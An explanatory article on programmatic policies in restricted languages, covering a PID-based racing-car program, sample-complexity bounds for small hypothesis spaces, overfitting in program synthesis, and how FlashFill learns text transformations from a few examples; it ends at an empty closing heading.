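# Programmatic policies and learning from few examples in restricted program languages

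## What is a programmatic policy?

A programmatic policy is a short program, in a deliberately limited programming language, that decides what an agent does. The agent might be a simulated car, a robot or a player in a game. The program reads the agent's sensors and returns an action, such as how far to press the accelerator. Researchers propose such programs as a readable and checkable alternative to the neural networks that usually do this job. The idea belongs to a wider group of methods in which a computer searches a small language for a program that does what someone needs. Some of these methods can learn a task from two or three examples. In all of them, the designers restrict in advance what the learner can express, and most of the advantages and drawbacks come from that restriction.

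### Policies, rewards and neural policies

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and observing the results. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment then changes and sometimes returns a number, called the reward. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, and the goal of learning is to find one that collects a lot of reward over time.

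Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, let a policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions so far. They score a policy π by its expected discounted reward:

R(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the average over all random outcomes.

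Their main test is The Open Racing Car Simulator, or TORCS, in which a controller has to drive a car around a track. Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the reward at each step of training as

r = V cos θ − V sin θ − V |trackPos|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the axis of the track, and trackPos is the car's distance from the centre line. Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi (2013), in *Simulated Car Racing Championship*, the manual for a TORCS competition, define trackPos so that the centre is 0 and the two edges are −1 and +1. A car doing 100 straight along the centre line therefore earns 100 per step, and the same car halfway to the edge earns 50.

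A neural policy computes the action with a trained neural network. The tutorial *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras* (yanpanlau, 2016) shows a typical one for TORCS. Its input is 29 numbers: the car's angle, 19 distances to the track edge in different directions, the track position, three speeds, four wheel speeds and the engine speed. These pass through a layer of 300 units and then a layer of 600, and the network outputs three numbers, for steering, accelerator and brake. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time to raise the reward.

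### Small languages and sketches

A programmatic policy replaces a neural network with a program in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with only the operations one kind of task needs. Spreadsheet formulas, for example, are written in a DSL. A grammar defines which programs the language contains by listing rules for building larger expressions out of smaller ones. Program synthesis is the automatic search through those programs for one that meets a specification, fits some examples or, as here, earns reward.

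The policy language of Verma and colleagues handles single numbers and sequences of numbers, such as the past readings of a sensor. An expression can be any of the following:

- a constant, or a variable that stands for an input;
- a basic operator, such as addition or a comparison, applied to smaller expressions;
- **peek**(x, i), which reads one entry of the sequence x. The index −1 means the latest reading and −2 the one before it;
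- **fold**(f, x), which runs along the sequence x and accumulates a result with the function f. With f set to +, the result is a sum.

The programs have no open-ended loops. A fold covers only the last few entries of a sequence (five in the racing experiments), so every program finishes after a bounded number of operations. Programs can also be very short. In Acrobot, a standard exercise, a two-link robot must swing its lower link above a certain height. The search returned a policy that uses only one of the robot's six sensors, pushing one way if the reading is below −0.1357 and the other way otherwise.

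Even a language this small contains an endless supply of programs, nearly all of them useless for driving. So the designers add a sketch: a restricted grammar that fixes the shape of the answer and leaves gaps for the search to fill. For the car they wrote this one, where a vertical bar means "or":

```
P ::= peek(ε − h_i, −1)
I ::= fold(+, ε − h_i)
D ::= peek(h_i, −2) − peek(h_i, −1)
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
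B ::= c0 + c1*peek(h_1, −1) + … + ck*peek(h_m, −1) > 0
      | B1 or B2 | B1 and B2
E ::= C | if B then E1 else E2
```

It is easiest to read from the bottom. A program E is either a controller C or a choice between two smaller programs, depending on a condition B. A condition compares a weighted sum of current sensor readings with zero, and conditions can combine through "and" and "or". A controller is a weighted sum of P, I and D, which the next part explains. The symbol h_i stands for the history of sensor i, and the various c's are gaps for numbers. The task is then to find, among all programs that the sketch permits, the one with the highest R. (In practice the search imitates a trained neural policy instead of chasing the reward directly.)

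People put a lot of knowledge into those lines. They decided that the car should switch between controllers of one well-known type, and left the machine to find the sensors, conditions and weights. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) built a language for moving through flat maps, in which a policy is a series of loops of the form "follow these local instructions until you reach that edge". They say that designing any such language is a compromise between making it rich enough to express the best policies and keeping it simple enough to read, verify and learn. They note that earlier work favored simpler forms, such as decision trees, finite state machines and the type of controller used in the racing sketch.

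### PID controllers

That controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering for holding some measured quantity near a target. Cruise control is a good picture of the job. Call the target ε and the latest reading o. The error is ε − o, positive when the reading is too low. A PID controller adds up three responses to it:

output = K_P × (present error) + K_I × (sum of recent errors) + K_D × (previous reading − latest reading)

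The proportional term grows as the reading gets further from the target. The integral term builds up while an error persists. The derivative term depends only on how the reading is changing. If the reading is climbing, this term is negative and reduces the output before the reading reaches the target. Tuning a PID controller means choosing the three multipliers K_P, K_I and K_D, which are called gains.

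### The acceleration program, line by line

Here is the accelerator policy that the search of Verma and colleagues produced on a track called Aalborg, with the notation slightly simplified:

```
if   (0.001 − peek(TrackPos, −1) > 0)
     and (0.001 + peek(TrackPos, −1) > 0)
then 3.97 * peek(0.44 − RPM, −1)
     + 0.01 * fold(+, 0.44 − RPM)
     + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, −2) − peek(RPM, −1))
else 3.97 * peek(0.40 − RPM, −1)
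     + 0.01 * fold(+, 0.40 − RPM)
     + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, −2) − peek(RPM, −1))
```

The program receives the histories of 29 sensors but uses only two, TrackPos (the track position) and RPM (the engine speed). The first and second comparisons together test whether TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001, which means the car is almost exactly on the centre line. On a road ten metres wide, this range extends five millimetres to either side of the line.

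Both branches are PID controllers for engine speed with the same gains, 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. They differ only in the target, which is 0.44 on the centre line and 0.40 off it. The targets are on a scale from 0 to 1, not in revolutions per minute, but a reader can't tell this from the program alone.

Suppose the car is centred and the engine speed has been steady at 0.40. The proportional term is 3.97 × 0.04, or about 0.159. The integral term adds five errors of 0.04 and multiplies the sum by 0.01, which gives 0.002. The derivative term is zero because nothing is changing. The terms add up to a pedal setting of about 0.16, where 0 is no gas and 1 is full gas. The table shows what happens when engine speed rises by 0.01 from 0.40.

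| Situation | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Total | Pedal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, steady at 0.40 | 0.159 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.161 | 0.16 |
| Centred, just risen to 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.002 | −0.488 | −0.367 | 0 |
| Centred, steady at 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.121 | 0.12 |
| Off centre, steady at 0.41 | −0.040 | −0.0005 | 0 | −0.040 | 0 |

When the engine speeds up, the proportional term shrinks a little because the gap to the target has shrunk. The integral term barely changes. The derivative term far outweighs both for one step, then vanishes once the engine speed settles. From this starting point, a rise of only 0.003 between two readings releases the accelerator completely. The program mostly counters sudden surges in engine speed, while gently moving it towards a target.

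Some less obvious things also come out of the arithmetic. The two branches always differ by the same amount, 0.161, whatever the engine is doing, so the whole "if" amounts to "add 16% of the pedal when centred". And the engine will not actually sit at 0.44. At exactly 0.44 and steady, the output is zero, and a car with no gas slows down. If holding speed takes a pedal of 0.2, the engine settles near 0.39. In a textbook PID controller the integral term would keep growing until it closed that gap, but a sum over five readings cannot grow. (The competition server that Loiacono and colleagues describe updates every 20 milliseconds; at that rate five readings cover about a tenth of a second.)

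Verma describes a similar program, with a band eleven times as wide and slightly different targets, as accelerating when the car is aligned with the axis of the track and slowing down otherwise. This is roughly right, but TrackPos measures the car's position, not its direction, so a car crossing the centre line at an angle also passes the test. When the car is off centre, the program above still gives gas whenever the engine is steady below 0.40.

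The program text above comes from a revised version of the paper, and the version in the 2018 conference proceedings probably contains a sign error. There, Verma and colleagues printed a program with gains of 4.92, 0.89 and 49.79, an extra constant at the front of each branch (1.96 and 1.78), and an integral term that adds 0.89 times the sum of the raw engine speeds instead of the errors. Taken literally, this program would keep the accelerator fully pressed, because both branches come to more than 3 at any steady engine speed. Five times 0.44 times 0.89 is 1.96, and five times 0.40 times 0.89 is 1.78. Each constant is therefore the target's share of a five-reading integral, and the sum of raw speeds should carry a minus sign. The limits that Verma states for this program's output, −54.53 and 53.03, also require the minus sign. A reader can find the error with hand arithmetic, which is an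 advantage of readable policies, although the 2021 thesis reprinted the plus sign.

### The same job in a network, and what the language is supposed to buy

The neural policy that Verma and colleagues trained for this car has three layers of 600 nodes each, plus some smaller ones. If every node feeds every node in the next layer, as is usual, the connections among those three layers alone have 720,000 weights. The acceleration program has six distinct constants. The network also steers, so a fair comparison includes the matching steering program, which adds only three more gains and a target of zero (the centre line).

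The kind of parameter matters more than the number of parameters. Each constant in the program has a role that a person can state, such as a target, a tolerance or a strength of response. Changing 0.44 to 0.46 raises the pedal value on the centre line by 0.08, before the simulator clips it to its range. A single weight in the network multiplies the output that one node passes to another, and its effect on the car depends on all the other weights, so its role can't be stated in the same way.

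The program cannot slow down for a bend before the car reaches it, because its two sensors carry no information about the road ahead. A network with inputs like yanpanlau's could learn to do this from its 19 distance readings.

Verma (2019), in *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*, claims three benefits that should make the tradeoff worthwhile. An eight-line example does not show whether any of them holds.

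One benefit is readability, since designers can choose a language that people understand. Walking through the acceleration program gives this some support, but it required knowledge of PID control, the sensor scales and the pedal's limits, none of which the program contains. Verma and colleagues concede that experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability, and they offer the program's compactness as evidence.

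Another possible benefit is a useful inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well. A learner confined to switching between PID controllers cannot memorise a separate response for each bend of the training track. This restriction might help on a new track, but it might equally rule out the best way to drive. Shabadi and colleagues write cautiously that the short size of programs compared with networks "would mean" that they can generalise well.

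The remaining claim is that properties of a programmatic policy can be proved. Existing verification software can check a formula made of a few additions, multiplications and comparisons for all inputs in a range, and Verma and colleagues proved two modest properties of their racing policies. How useful such a proof is depends on whether anyone needs the property. Proving the output limits, for example, adds little because the simulator clips the pedal to its own range anyway.

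## Why can a restricted set of hypotheses be learned from few examples?

A learner must decide what to do in cases it hasn't seen, and its examples alone don't determine the answer. For example, suppose a car has three yes/no sensors (bend ahead, fast, wet road) and must learn when to brake. There are eight possible situations, and a rule chooses "brake" or "don't brake" in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. These rules make up the hypothesis space, the set of all rules the learner can output.

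An instructor now shows the right action in four of the eight situations. Sixteen of the 256 rules agree with all four examples. In each of the other situations, eight of the sixteen brake and eight don't, so the learner has no grounds for choosing. More examples don't help with the situations not yet shown. Even after seven, two rules remain, one that brakes in the eighth situation and one that doesn't. Tom Mitchell argued more generally in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner with no inductive bias, and so no reason to prefer one fitting rule to another, can only repeat what its trainer has shown it.

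A restricted learner can only choose rules of the form "brake when all of these conditions hold". A rule can require each of the three sensors to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, which makes 3³ = 27 rules. The table shows how many rules fit the same four examples.

| Example | Correct action | Left of 256 | Left of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend, fast, wet | Brake | 128 | 8 |
| Bend, fast, dry | Brake | 64 | 4 |
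| No bend, fast, dry | Don't brake | 32 | 2 |
| Bend, slow, dry | Don't brake | 16 | 1 |

The surviving rule is "brake when there is a bend ahead and the car is fast", and it also specifies whether to brake in the four situations the instructor never showed. The version space is the set of rules consistent with every example so far. Here it shrank to a single rule because the learner could not express the other 229.

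### Restriction and preference

A learner cannot find a rule that a hard restriction makes impossible to express, however much data it sees. If a soft preference only ranks the rule lower, the learner reaches it once the examples have eliminated the rules ranked above it.

A DSL usually both limits which programs can be expressed and ranks them. In *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, Ellis, Morales and colleagues (2018) attach a weight to each operation in a language. These weights give every program a probability, and the search tries the most probable programs first. Their system also changes the language as it runs. Starting with general list operations and 109 text-editing tasks, each with four examples, it built a dozen new functions from existing operations. One of them abbreviates a sequence of words to its initials. The original language could already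 express that program, but only as a long construction that a search would reach late. The new function reduces it to a single call, which changes its ranking without changing the set of programs the language can express.

### How many examples a finite space needs

In *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their textbook on learning theory, Kearns and Vazirani (1994) prove a simple bound on the number of examples needed when the hypothesis space H is finite. They make the strong assumptions that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the answers contain no mistakes, and the true rule is in H.

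Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of random cases. A bad rule matches one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and it matches m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in H. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

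P(some bad rule fits all m examples) ≤ |H| (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ |H| e^(−εm)

To keep this below a small number δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

The learner can then output any rule that fits the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution.

With ε = δ = 0.05, learning requires 337 examples for a space of a million programs and about 13,900 for the space of all programs that fit in 1,000 bits. The requirement depends on the logarithm of the number of programs, so doubling that number adds only 14 examples, and a language can contain a great many programs and still be learnable.

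The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, which can be far more than necessary. For the 27 braking rules it gives 126, although there are only eight situations and four well-chosen examples were enough. Its assumptions are also easy to break. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) stress in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that such results are for a setting with noiseless, independent samples. A driver's observations are not independent, because each depends on what the driver did just before. A new race track also means a new distribution, for which the bound guarantees nothing.

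### Short programs or scarce programs

Most DSLs contain infinitely many programs, which makes |H| useless as it stands. The repair is to allow long programs a smaller share of the risk. Write each program h as a string of L(h) bits, in a code where no program's string is the beginning of another's. The numbers 2^(−L(h)) then add up to at most 1. If each program gets a failure chance of δ × 2^(−L(h)), the total stays below δ, and the same derivation shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program that fits all m examples has

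error(h) ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

Suppose a program fits 1,500 examples and δ is again 0.05. If the program is 100 bits long, its error is at most 4.8%. If it is 1,000 bits long, the limit is 46%, which is of little use.

Blumer and colleagues (1987) introduced this line of argument in *Occam's Razor*. They proved that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the data gives a fast method for learning in the sense above. Kearns and Vazirani require only that the rule's length grow more slowly than the number of examples. A lookup table doesn't meet this requirement because it uses at least one bit to store each example, so its length grows at least in proportion to the number of examples and the bound never becomes useful. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, strengthens an earlier proof of a partial converse, which is that when a class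 of rules allows lists of exceptions, learnability implies that some compressing method of this kind exists.

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the theorem but denies that it shows simple rules are more likely to be true. He argues that the proof works because there are few short strings. For n examples, he constructs a set of only about n / ln n rules whose serial numbers are so large that nearly all of them are long and complicated programs. The same guarantee holds for this set, and for any other small set, however complicated its rules, if someone fixes it before looking at the data.

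This seems right, and it matters for DSLs. The mathematics shows that a learner needs fewer examples when designers allow fewer programs, but it doesn't show that they chose the right ones. Designers have to use their knowledge of the task to choose well.

### From hundreds of examples to three

337 examples is still far more than two or three, mostly because the bound accounts for wrong programs that are right almost 95% of the time. Far fewer examples are enough to rule out a program that is nearly always wrong.

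Suppose each of a million wrong programs matches a random example with probability 0.001. On average, 1,000 of them match the first example, 1 matches the first two, and 0.001 match the first three. Two examples are still not enough to reliably rule out every wrong program. If the programs match or fail independently of each other, at least one matches both examples 63% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to other probabilities.

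| Chance that a wrong program matches one example | Examples needed to eliminate a million such programs, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 328 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 3 |

(The top row is slightly below 337 because it skips the last approximation in the derivation.)

A wrong rule plausibly has a low probability of matching an example when the output is long. It can get a yes/no answer right by luck half the time, but it will rarely turn "Jane Morris Goodall" into "J. M. Goodall". Ellis and colleagues use this example to show how much people infer from a single pair, since most would guess that "Richard Erskine Leakey" should become "R. E. Leakey".

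But real programs don't all have the same probability of matching an example, and those that are nearly right are harder to rule out. One program for this task ends its output with the last word of the name, and another ends it with the third word. If 2% of the names in a spreadsheet don't have exactly three words, the two programs agree on the other 98%. Three random examples fail to distinguish them 94% of the time, and it takes 149 to distinguish them with 95% confidence. If the million programs include ten that are nearly right in this way, the average number of wrong programs that still match after three examples rises from 0.001 to about 9.4.

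Sometimes the competing hypotheses are even more alike. *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration* (Lau, Domingos and Weld, 2000) describes SMARTedit, a text editor that learns repetitive edits from a user's demonstrations. If the user moves the cursor to the end of the next "PBD", she may have been searching for "PBD", for "BD" or just for "D". These searches give different results only when another "D" or "BD" comes before the "PBD", so a second demonstration without one rules out none of them.

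Users don't pick their examples at random, and their choices can raise or lower the number of examples needed. SMARTedit's rules for moving between rows include "go to row C" and "move down by C rows" for every whole number C, an infinite set. If the user moves from row 3 to row 5, two rules are left, "go to row 5" and "move down by 2 rows". A second demonstration from row 5 to row 7 leaves only "move down by 2 rows". So two examples can be enough for an infinite set of rules when each example determines the missing number. But if both demonstrations go from row 3 to row 5, the second rules out neither of the two remaining rules. People who fill in the top few rows of a spreadsheet may well give examples that resemble each other in this way.

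### A language can be too small or too large

All of this assumes that the language can express the right rule. If it can't, the learner can't learn that rule, which Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) call a fundamental difficulty of learning in a fixed language.

The braking problem shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose the right rule is "brake if there is a bend ahead or the road is wet", which none of the 27 rules expresses. The instructor shows the same four situations as before, and only the last answer changes, to "brake". Again, only one rule fits all four examples. That rule is "brake when there is a bend ahead", and it is wrong in two of the four unseen situations. An example with no bend and a wet road would empty the version space and show that the right rule is not among the 27, but the learner has no reason to request one while a rule still fits.

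The obvious remedy is a richer language, and Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured its drawbacks in *Overfitting in Synthesis*. They studied tools that, in each round, propose a program that fits the examples so far. A verifier then either proves the program correct or returns a counterexample, which becomes another example. The task was to find loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop and help prove that the surrounding code is correct. Padhi and colleagues ran five tools on 180 problems with six grammars, ranging from simple equalities to arbitrary integer arithmetic.

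With each richer grammar, the tools solved some new problems, but every tool also failed on some that it had solved with a smaller grammar. Adding multiplication by a constant made one tool, CVC4, fail on 21 problems that it had solved before. Another tool, LoopInvGen, behaved as follows on a problem called fib_19.

| Grammar | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Equalities | no solution | – |
| Intervals | 19 | 0.32 s |
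| Octagons | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano (arbitrary arithmetic) | 88 | 68.0 s |

The tool found the same invariant with the Polyhedra and Peano grammars, but the Peano grammar allowed it to propose odd conditions along the way, such as (m − n)(x − y) = 1, which happened to fit the examples so far. This is overfitting, where a rule fits the examples seen but fails on others.

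When a richer grammar slowed LoopInvGen down, though, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of cases, so the slowdown came mostly from searching through more programs rather than from overfitting. The number of rounds rose in 27%, which is the sign of overfitting. The counterexamples came from a verifier, so these counts show the same tradeoff in working software but don't test the random-sampling bound directly. Padhi and colleagues prove a version of the tradeoff for finite sets of inputs and outputs. Once a grammar expresses enough different functions, every learner has some problem that it can't solve from m examples, even when the verifier picks the most helpful ones.

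To remedy this, they ran several copies of a tool at once, each with a different grammar, and took the first answer that passed. This in effect replaced a restriction with a preference and kept much of the benefit of both, since a smaller grammar often finishes first but the larger one remains available. With this setup, failures tended to fall as the richest grammar grew. They also built a version that interleaves the grammars in a single search, which beat the winner of the 2018 competition for such tools in its category, with a fivefold average speedup.

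### Large neural networks

Neural networks seem to be a counterexample to this argument. The three main layers of the racing network described earlier have 720,000 weights in total. At 32 bits each, that is 23 million bits, and the simple bound requires about 320 million examples. Networks often do well with far fewer. They can also fit random labels perfectly, so the hypothesis space doesn't prevent them from memorising, yet they generalise when the labels are real. In the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, Shah found it "exceedingly strange" that a network's errors on new data could keep falling as the network grew, even after its training error had reached zero.

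Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the size of the hypothesis space is the wrong thing to measure. His simplest example is a polynomial with many terms, in which higher powers of x are penalised more. If the data lie on a line, the model fits a line. If the data are more complicated, it uses the higher terms. In his tests on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every sample size. The flexible model did no worse than the restricted one because the penalty strongly favoured simple fits.

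The formal version gives each hypothesis a weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

where n is the number of examples. A hard restriction is the special case in which every rule outside the language has weight zero. The formula also drops the requirement that the true rule be in the space, since the training error may be above zero. This has a price. For a million equally weighted programs and a margin of 0.05, n rises from 337 to about 3,360.

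For a network, Wilson bases the weight on the size of the trained network's compressed file. With 50,000 examples, the network must compress all the way down to about 1,400 bits, the length of a modest program, for the margin to fall to ten percentage points. Some networks do compress far enough to give useful guarantees. Wilson reports one with millions of parameters whose error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, is provably at most 16.6% with at least 95% probability.

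A small hypothesis space is only one way to learn from limited data. Wilson calls hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. His best evidence is that networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well on molecules as networks with the symmetry built in, and that similar soft preferences did much better when the data were only roughly symmetric. This is a good argument about prediction, but there are other reasons to restrict a language, such as making programs readable or properties provable. Wilson also regards it as an open question why larger networks end up more compressible, so the theory can certify a trained network without fully explaining where its preference for compressible solutions came from.

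With two or three examples, the formula gives neither side a useful guarantee. At n = 3 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.71 even for a rule given all the weight. So few examples can rule out badly wrong programs, but they can't correct a poor ranking of the rest. If a spreadsheet user wants the last word of each name and not the third, the tool has to favour "last word" before she types anything. In FlashFill, the example-driven tool in Microsoft Excel, a ranking function provides this preference, and a language model can supply a similar one from its training text.

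## How does FlashFill learn a text transformation from two or three examples?

FlashFill fills in a spreadsheet column after the user types the first few cells. If the user has a column of full names and types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", FlashFill looks for a program that turns the full name into the typed text, then runs it on the remaining rows. This is programming by example, a kind of program synthesis in which the user supplies only inputs and desired outputs. Microsoft released FlashFill with Excel 2013.

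Gulwani's *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011) traces the idea to Excel help forums, where people mostly explained what they wanted by posting examples. One user needed the phone number from lines like "John DOE 3 Data [TS]865-000-0000 - - 453442-00 06-23-2009". An expert suggested taking the 12 characters after the first "]", which failed on a line with no bracket. The expert then suggested taking three characters before the first hyphen and eight after it, which failed on a line containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The expert's third suggestion, to look for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, worked. Such exchanges could last for days, while Gulwani's prototype did the expert's part in under a tenth of a second on average.

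### The language

In simplified form, the prototype's language looks like this:

```
P ::= switch (b1, e1), …, (bn, en)
e ::= concatenate(f1, …, fn)
f ::= constant text | substring(cell, p1, p2) | loop(w, e)
p ::= fixed position k | Pos(r1, r2, c)
r ::= a sequence of tokens
```

A FlashFill program builds its output by joining pieces. A piece can be constant text or a substring of an input cell. The program locates each end of a substring by a fixed position, counted from the left or right of the cell, or by patterns in the surrounding text. Pos(r1, r2, c) means the c-th place where the text just before matches pattern r1 and the text just after matches pattern r2, and a negative c counts from the right. Patterns consist of tokens such as "a run of digits", "a run of capital letters", "a hyphen" or "the end of the cell".

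Locating where a piece of text starts and ends is often easier than describing what it contains. A forum user wanted the quantities from product names such as "CHORE BOY HD SC SPNG 1 PK" and "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ". The tokens can't describe every possible quantity, but every quantity in the column starts at the first digit and runs to the end of the cell.

A loop repeats an expression with w = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it no longer applies. For example, looping over "the w-th run of capital letters" turns "International Business Machines" into "IBM". A switch chooses between several expressions by counting pattern matches in the input.

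Gulwani restricted FlashFill's language so that patterns can't contain alternatives such as "a digit or a hyphen", and a switch can only appear at the outermost level. These limits make it feasible to list every pattern that matches around a given position. The language also has no operations that depend on what text means, so it can't turn a date into a day of the week.

### Storing every program that fits one example

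Many programs turn "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace". One prints the constant "Lovelace", another copies characters 5 to 12, another copies everything after the first space, and another copies the last word. Others build the output from pieces, such as the constant "Love" followed by the last four characters of the cell.

The output has eight letters, so a program could split it at any of seven gaps, which makes 2⁷ = 128 ways to split. Even without patterns, a program can produce each piece in at least five ways, either as a constant or as a substring whose start and end are each counted from the left or the right. There are then five options for the first piece and six at each gap (no split, or a split and five options for the next piece). That makes at least 5 × 6⁷ programs, or about 1.4 million, and patterns add many more. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and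 Gulwani, 2015) counts more than ten million programs that turn "Roger" into "Mr. Roger".

FlashFill represents these programs with a graph instead of writing each one out. The graph has nine nodes, one for each position in "Lovelace" from before the L to after the final e. An edge runs from each node to every later node, so there are 36 edges, one for each possible piece of the output. Each edge stores all the expressions that produce its piece. Any path from the first node to the last is a way to split the output, and choosing one expression from each edge on the path gives a complete program.

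The edge labels are also compact, because the graph keeps the possible starts of a substring in one list and the possible ends in another. With 1,000 descriptions of each, 2,000 entries represent a million substring expressions. The method also groups tokens that match the same text. In "Ada Lovelace", "a run of letters" and "a run of letters or digits" match the same places, so they share an entry until another example contains text that they match differently.

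This technique is called version space algebra. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001) developed it in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* for SMARTedit, a text editor that learns from demonstrations. The algebra builds large version spaces from small ones, mainly through unions and joins. A union pools the members of several spaces, and a join combines any member of one space with any member of another without listing the combinations. Joins save so much memory because the choices are independent, since once an example fixes where a substring starts and ends, any description of the start works with any description of the end.

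### What a second example removes

Suppose the user now types "Hopper" next to "Grace Brewster Hopper".

| Program | Ada Lovelace | Grace Brewster Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| The constant "Lovelace" | Lovelace | Lovelace |
| Characters 5 to 12 | Lovelace | e Brewst |
| Text after the first space | Lovelace | Brewster Hopper |
| Last word | Lovelace | Hopper |

Only the last of these programs fits both examples. To find it without running the programs one at a time, FlashFill builds a graph for the new example and intersects it with the first graph. The new graph has seven nodes because "Hopper" has six letters, so the intersection has 9 × 7 = 63 nodes, each pairing a position in "Lovelace" with a position in "Hopper". An edge between two pairs keeps only the expressions that appear on both original edges. The programs that fit both examples are the paths from the pair of starting positions to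 the pair of final positions.

The intersection works on small sets of numbers. "Lovelace" begins after the first space from the left, which is also the first from the right, so the graph records the possible counts as {1, −1}. "Hopper" begins after the second of two spaces, which gives {2, −1}. The sets share only −1, so the intersection removes "after the first space" and keeps "after the last space". With fixed positions, "Lovelace" starts at 4 from the left or −9 from the right, and "Hopper" starts at 15 or −7. No fixed position fits both examples because these sets share no number.

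Many programs are still left. Here are four of them, with their outputs on three new names:

| Surviving program | John von Neumann | Tim Berners-Lee | John McCarthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text after the last space | Neumann | Berners-Lee | McCarthy |
| Last run of letters | Neumann | Lee | McCarthy |
| From the last capital letter to the end | Neumann | Lee | Carthy |
| Text after the last capitalised word that a space follows | von Neumann | Berners-Lee | McCarthy |

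If the user corrects the middle name to "Berners-Lee", that rules out the programs in the second and third rows of the table. The remaining two programs give different results for "von Neumann", but that doesn't matter if the user's spreadsheet has no such name. Gulwani points out that a spreadsheet tool only has to narrow the set down to programs that agree on the user's rows, even if more than one remains.

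### When no single program fits

Sometimes the intersection is empty. A user who wants phone numbers in one format might give "323-708-7700", which should stay as it is, and "745-8139", which should become "425-745-8139" because the area code is missing. No single sequence of pieces produces both outputs, so FlashFill has to put the examples in different branches of a switch.

The method starts with each example in its own group. It merges two groups if at least one program fits all the examples in both. When several merges are possible, it picks the one that seems to allow the most later merges, and it stops when no two groups can merge. Then it searches for a condition on the inputs that separates the groups. For the phone numbers, the condition is "the cell contains at least three runs of digits". The program joins the three numbers with hyphens if the condition holds, and otherwise prints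 "425-" and joins the two numbers in the cell.

Fewer groups are better because a program with a separate branch for each example would always fit the examples but generalise badly, much like the lookup table in the previous section. The merging is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking step each time and never goes back, so it might miss a program that exists. Gulwani could not prove that this never happens, but he had not found a case where it did.

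The same method can catch typing mistakes. One user typed "Kimberley, J." as the output for "Kimberly Jones" and gave correct outputs for Otis Daniels and Mary Leslie. The prototype could not merge the misspelled example with the other two, and it found no condition to separate them because all three inputs looked alike. It set the misspelled example aside, learned from the other two and suggested "Kimberly, J.".

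### Choosing among the survivors

Several programs can fit the same examples, so FlashFill uses a ranking function to choose which one's output to show the user. Gulwani wrote the original function by hand, on the principle that simpler programs are more likely to be right. It favours programs with fewer pieces, substrings over constants, patterns over fixed positions, and tokens that cover more kinds of character. With "Ada Lovelace" as the only example, these preferences rule out the constant "Lovelace" and "characters 5 to 12". They don't determine whether to take the text after the first space or the last, so the user has to give a second example.

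A simple preference that works for one task can also fail on another. When "Roger" becomes "Mr. Roger", the "r" after the "M" should be a constant, because a program that copies it from the end of "Roger" would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon". But when "Mark Sipser" becomes "M.Sipser", the program should copy the "M" from the input, although that piece is just as short. The right choice depends on several clues together, such as whether the neighbouring characters are constants and whether the piece is a capital letter.

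Singh and Gulwani therefore trained the ranking function on data. Each program gets a score, which is a weighted sum of features like these. For training, they took tasks with several examples each. A program that fits all the examples of its task counts as right, and a program that fits one example but not all of them counts as wrong. They chose the weights to reduce

loss = Σ sign( best score of a wrong program − best score of a right program )

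where the sum runs over the training examples. An example adds 1 if a wrong program comes out on top and subtracts 1 if a right one does. (They replaced "sign" and "best" with smooth approximations so that they could adjust the weights gradually.) Only the top program matters here. If one right program beats every wrong one, the user gets the right output, however badly the other right programs score.

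Scoring each program individually would take far too long, so the features have to fit the graph's structure. FlashFill scores the pieces first, then finds the best path with a method similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The learned ranking added about 20 milliseconds per task on average.

### How many examples it takes

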